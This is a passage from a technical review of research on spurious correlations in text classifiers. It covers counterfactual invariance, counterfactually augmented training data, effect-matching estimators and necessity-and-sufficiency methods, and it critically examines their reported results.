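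They model such correlations as the result of rejection. A collector draws texts from a balanced pool and, whenever a negative text contains "amazing", discards it with probability r and draws again. The share of positive texts among those with "amazing" is then 1/(2 − r), or two thirds if r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way makes the deviation from one half easier to detect but does not remove it.

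Models pick up these correlations. For each class in the inference dataset SNLI, Gardner and colleagues chose 50 words with a strong statistical association with the class and 50 with a weak one, and gave each word on its own to a fine-tuned model. The model assigned the class a higher probability when given the strongly associated words than when given the weakly associated ones, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not show how the model treats the words in a sentence.

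In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) argues that asking whether a word is informative about the label is different from asking whether changing the word would change the label. His example is a small grammar for sentences such as "The pizza was not too greasy". Each sentence has a food, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective. Only the verb phrase and the adjective affect the sentiment.

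The grammar produces the combinations of food and sentiment with these probabilities:

- pizza and positive, or sushi and negative: (1 + α)/4 each
- pizza and negative, or sushi and positive: (1 − α)/4 each

A sentence about pizza is therefore positive with probability (1 + α)/2. If α is 0.6, this probability is 80%, so "pizza" is informative about sentiment. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment.

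For the opposite case, let β₊ be the share of positive sentences that contain no negation, and β₋ the share of negative sentences that contain none. If both are one half, the four combinations of sentiment and negation are equally common.

| | Favourable adjective | Unfavourable adjective |
|---|---|---|
| No negation | "was delicious": positive | "was disappointing": negative |
| Negation | "wasn't delicious": negative | "wasn't disappointing": positive |

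"Delicious" and "wasn't" each occur equally often in positive and negative sentences, so neither word alone is informative about the sentiment. But changing either one always reverses the sentiment.

Such balance is very unlikely in practice, because negation is uninformative only if β₊ = β₋, and the adjective only if β₊ = 1 − β₋. If people negate 10% of both positive and negative sentences, favourable adjectives appear in 90% of the positive sentences and 10% of the negative ones, which nobody would call a bias in the data. Eisenstein concludes that a correlation is worth removing when a word predicts the label but replacing the word would not change the label, and that identifying such correlations requires knowledge of the task.

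The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" helps if the aim is to classify film reviews accurately, but object to it when the aim is to test understanding. Eisenstein's criterion seems more useful for somebody auditing a working classifier, because it would flag "pizza" but not "delicious". But it doesn't distinguish "delicious" from "wasn't", since the sentiment depends on both. Anyone who wants to stop a classifier from relying heavily on negation therefore needs another reason.

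### Labels that come before the text

All of these definitions depend on what would happen to the label if a word changed. That makes sense when annotators label a finished text. If the label is the opinion the reviewer held before writing, no word affects it, and "excellent" has a probability of necessity of zero, just like "Titanic". It is then more useful to ask which words the reviewer would have changed if their opinion had been different. They would probably have dropped "excellent" but kept "Titanic". Kaushik and colleagues allow for both causal directions in their informal definition.

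In both cases, Veitch and colleagues aim for counterfactual invariance. A classifier is counterfactually invariant to a feature if its prediction for every text would be the same had the feature been different. Checking this directly requires counterfactual texts, so they derive patterns that an invariant classifier must show in ordinary data, and train classifiers to show them. The right pattern depends on whether the label or the text came first.

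In a set of film reviews, the feature might be genre and the label the reviewer's opinion. If 800 of 1,000 romantic comedy reviews are positive, compared with 200 of 1,000 horror reviews, a classifier that ignores genre and correctly classifies 90% of both positive and negative reviews will label 74% of the romantic comedy reviews positive and 26% of the horror reviews. This gap is correct because the reviewers' opinions differ by genre. The classifier should be required to recognise the same share of positive reviews in both genres, and the same share of negative reviews in both.

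Now suppose that moderators label comments as toxic after reading them, on two forums that each have their own slang. Half of the comments on each forum contain an insult. Moderators on the lenient forum label only the insulting comments toxic, while those on the strict forum also label half of the remaining comments toxic. A classifier that flags insults and ignores slang flags 50% of the comments on both forums, so here the overall rates should be equal. The rates differ among comments labeled toxic, where the classifier flags all of them on the lenient forum but only two thirds on the strict one.

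On the forums, the label is a collider because insults and the moderators' strictness both cause it. Requiring equal rates within each label would therefore penalise this classifier for working correctly, as requiring equal overall rates would penalise the film classifier. The right comparison also depends on the source of the correlation. If the correlation came from how people selected comments for the collection, and slang had no effect on the label, comparing rates within labels would be right even though the text came before the label.

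A classifier can show the right pattern without being invariant, because it could respond to slang in opposite directions in different comments. Veitch and colleagues' main results also assume a purely spurious relation, as with "Titanic", so they offer little help with "not".

### Training on counterfactual texts

One remedy for a classifier that relies on features it shouldn't is to train it on texts in which those features no longer predict the label. Kaushik and colleagues paid people to rewrite film reviews, making only the changes needed to reverse the label. For training, they had 1,707 original reviews and one revision of each.

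Whether a word still helps predict the verdict depends on whether the editors change it. If 80 of 100 reviews containing "romantic" are positive, and editors reverse the verdicts but leave the word in place, they add 80 negative and 20 positive reviews. The combined data then have 100 reviews of each kind containing "romantic", so the word is no longer informative. "Excellent" remains informative because editors remove it from positive reviews and may add it to negative ones. The combined data thus reflect the causal criterion as the editors understand it.

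Gardner and colleagues calculate that edited texts meet the stricter principle, that no single word should predict the label, only if the edits reverse the label about half the time, regardless of which words change. In a set of edited yes-or-no questions, where the median reversal rate across words was 43%, most words stopped being informative about the label. In a set of edited film reviews, where the label always changed, the correlations looked the same as before, which is not a failure if a word like "amazing" should predict praise.

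The accuracy of a small recurrent network, in per cent, was as follows.

| Training data | Original reviews | Revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3 | 55.7 |
| Revised | 62.5 | 89.1 |
| Both | 81.7 | 92.0 |

The fall from 79.3% to 55.7% suggests that the network relied on words that the editors considered irrelevant. The network could also have failed to understand the editors' techniques, such as sarcastic quotation marks. The gain from training on both sets is weaker evidence, because the combined set is twice as large. Models trained on both sets were also less sensitive to mentions of genre, which is more direct evidence.

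Minimal edits can also teach a classifier to ignore words that matter. If an editor turns "dull and overlong" into "gripping but overlong", the complaint about length appears in both the negative and the positive version. In the combined data, "overlong" could look as irrelevant as "romantic". Two people who revised the same review often changed different places, with an average overlap of only 25.5%, and 16.2% for the longest reviews.

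For natural language inference, the benefit may come from having more examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding edited examples improved results on other datasets, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary examples. The edited examples sometimes made models less robust to difficult test cases. Zhang and colleagues' gains in relation classification could also come from having more examples.

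### Matching the effect on the label

Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, propose to make each feature's effect on the prediction match its effect on the label, instead of reducing the effect on the prediction to zero. In their example, a rating such as "8/10" in a film review can mislead a classifier when the text is plainly negative, but it helps when the text is ambiguous.

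They first estimate the effect of a word T on the label Y, with the rest of the text X held fixed:

effect = average of [g(X, 1) − g(X, 0)] + average of α(X, T) × [Y − g(X, T)]

Here g is a model that predicts the label with the word present (1) or absent (0). Its estimate of the word's effect may include the effects of other features that usually occur with it, and the second average uses the model's errors to correct this. The weight α is large for texts that are unusual for their value of T, such as a peaceful comment containing "kill".

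The standard formula for α divides by the probability that the word occurs in such a text, so a probability of 0.01 gives a weight of 100. Bansal and Sharma avoid the division by learning α directly. The ideal weight, α*, has the property that for any function f of the text, the average of α* × f equals the average of f(X, 1) − f(X, 0). They want α to be as close as possible to α*, so they minimise the average of

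(α* − α)² = α*² − 2α*α + α²

The first term doesn't depend on α, and the property replaces the average of α*α with the average of α(X, 1) − α(X, 0). This leaves the average of α² − 2[α(X, 1) − α(X, 0)], which contains no unknown quantity.

One test of the estimator used online comments with an added artificial word whose known effect was 0.50. When only 5% of the data provided overlap, BERT's average error was 0.015 with learned weights, 0.174 without correction and 0.314 with the standard weights. With 1% overlap and a smaller model, the error with learned weights rose to 0.156, so the method still needs some unusual texts.

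The training method adds or removes the word in existing texts and uses the estimated effect to set how often the label should change. The table compares this method with a version that sets the effect to zero. Average group accuracy gives equal weight to the four combinations of word and label, so it falls when a classifier fails on texts that break the usual correlation.

| Data | Training | Total accuracy | Average group accuracy |
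|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, artificial word | ordinary | 87.8 | 51.0 |
| | effect set to zero | 87.0 | 52.0 |
| | effect matched | 87.6 | 52.4 |
| Comments, "kill" | ordinary | 79.4 | 65.2 |
| | effect set to zero | 78.9 | 65.9 |
| | effect matched | 79.7 | 66.3 |
| Film reviews, high rating | ordinary | 89.0 | 56.3 |
| | effect set to zero | 89.3 | 68.0 |
| | effect matched | 89.4 | 63.4 |

On the comments, matching the effect gave 0.4 points higher group accuracy than setting it to zero. Bansal and Sharma call the zero version "substantially worse" for "kill", which overstates a difference of this size. On the film reviews, the zero version had much better group accuracy and almost the same total accuracy. Deleting the rating gave the best group accuracy, 76.8%, but reduced total accuracy to 78.7%.

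The film result may have a causal explanation. The labels in this dataset come from the scores reviewers gave the films on the website, so changing "8/10" in the text would not change the label. The estimated effect of 0.53 assumes that the text causes the label. If the reviewer's opinion caused both the text and the label, the rating in the text is good evidence of the label but has no effect on it, so matching an effect is the wrong goal. The experiments therefore support the estimator better than they support the case for matching.

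A correct estimate of a feature's effect may also be a bad target for the classifier. In the toxicity data, "gay" raised the probability of a toxic label by 22 percentage points and "black" by 13, compared with 15 for "racist" and almost nothing for "guys". Bansal and Sharma suspect bias among the annotators. A classifier that matched these effects would reproduce the bias, so they recommend setting the target to zero in such cases. Deciding when to do this requires knowing what the label is supposed to mean, which the data don't show.

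### Training with necessity and sufficiency

Two methods from 2025 use necessity and sufficiency to choose what a classifier should rely on. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2025) applies them to the numbers in BERT's last layer. Zhou and Zhu first fine-tune BERT with a penalty that makes these numbers less correlated. They then retrain only the final layer, giving more weight to groups of examples that the first model got wrong. The retraining objective also favors a high probability that each number is both necessary and sufficient.

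That probability cannot be computed exactly, so they use a lower bound. Pearl's bound is

P(correct class with the number) − P(correct class without it)

or zero if this is negative. The formula in the paper subtracts the probability of a wrong class without the number, which appears to be a mistake. Say the classifier gives the correct class 0.9. If deleting a number leaves this at 0.9, the number is unnecessary, and Pearl's bound is 0, but the printed formula gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If deletion lowers it to 0.2, Pearl's bound is 0.7 and the printed formula gives 0.1. If the code follows the printed formula, training rewards a classifier for not depending on any single number.

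Accuracy on the worst group of examples improved on all four datasets.

| Data | Ordinary training | Best earlier method without group labels | Zhou and Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| Natural language inference | 67.9 | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| Restaurant and business reviews, author's style | 85.0 | 85.8 | 88.7 |
| Beer reviews, irrelevant comments | 90.0 | 92.0 | 93.0 |

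These results come from single runs, and most of the gain over ordinary training doesn't depend on the causal reward. On the reviews with altered style, training with the other two components reached 87.0%, and adding the causal reward raised this to 88.7%. If there were 231 test reviews in this group, which would fit the percentages, the difference is four reviews.

Even with Pearl's formula, the reward would measure what is necessary for the classifier's own output. If the classifier relies on style, style will count as necessary, so the score cannot show which features affect the true label. Zhou and Zhu report that Shapley-based scores for irrelevant comments in beer reviews fell to about an eighth of what they were under ordinary training. But they don't give the scores for relevant words, which may have fallen too. Each review has a relevant and an irrelevant part, so replacing the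 irrelevant part would have tested the classifier's reliance on it directly.

Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, study the effects of words on the true label. They observe that the average effect of a sentiment word shrinks when similar words surround it. In book reviews, a favourable word had an average effect of 0.55 when the other favourable and unfavourable words were equally numerous, and 0.24 when the other favourable words outnumbered the unfavourable ones by three. A method that looks for large effects could therefore mistake "excellent" for an irrelevant word.

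Let p₁ be the probability of a positive label with the word and p₀ the probability without it, for the same remaining text. If the word never makes a text less positive, their formulas simplify to

- necessity = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁
- sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀)

Necessity and sufficiency are both the ordinary effect, p₁ − p₀, on a different scale. For "excellent" in a review that also says "marvelous", p₁ might be 0.98 and p₀ 0.90. The effect and the necessity are then both only 0.08, but the sufficiency is 0.80. In this example, sufficiency solves the problem of surrounding words, while necessity hardly helps. Neither removes confounding, because any bias in p₁ − p₀ carries over to both.

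The method assumes that a word always pushes in one direction. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for negation, since "not" makes "good" negative and "bad" positive. The method is therefore unsuitable for "not", the word that shows why necessity and sufficiency need separating.

They rank candidate words by the two scores and treat about the top 20% as causal. Training then keeps a review's vector close to the vector it has without the words judged spurious, and moves it away from the vector it has without the causal words. When they trained on one kind of review and tested on another, accuracy was on average 2.0 percentage points higher than with ordinary training and 0.9 points higher than with TarNet, a method based on average effects. Their method was the best in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and datasets.

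The classifier's better accuracy on new kinds of review may come from relying less on spurious words, but the extra training objective could also help in other ways. A separate test supports the diagnosis more directly. The method's rankings agreed with a list of causal words better than those of effect-based methods did. A language model had drawn up the list, and people had checked it. This is evidence that the method finds words readers associate with sentiment. Showing that the trained classifier ignores the other words would require changing them in test reviews and checking whether the predictions stay the same.

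The method also needs enough examples of each word to estimate its effect, because it analyses each word's presence or absence separately. *Text Embedding as Treatment*, a follow-up by Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), instead uses a single model trained across groups of similar contexts, which can also score rare and unfamiliar words.
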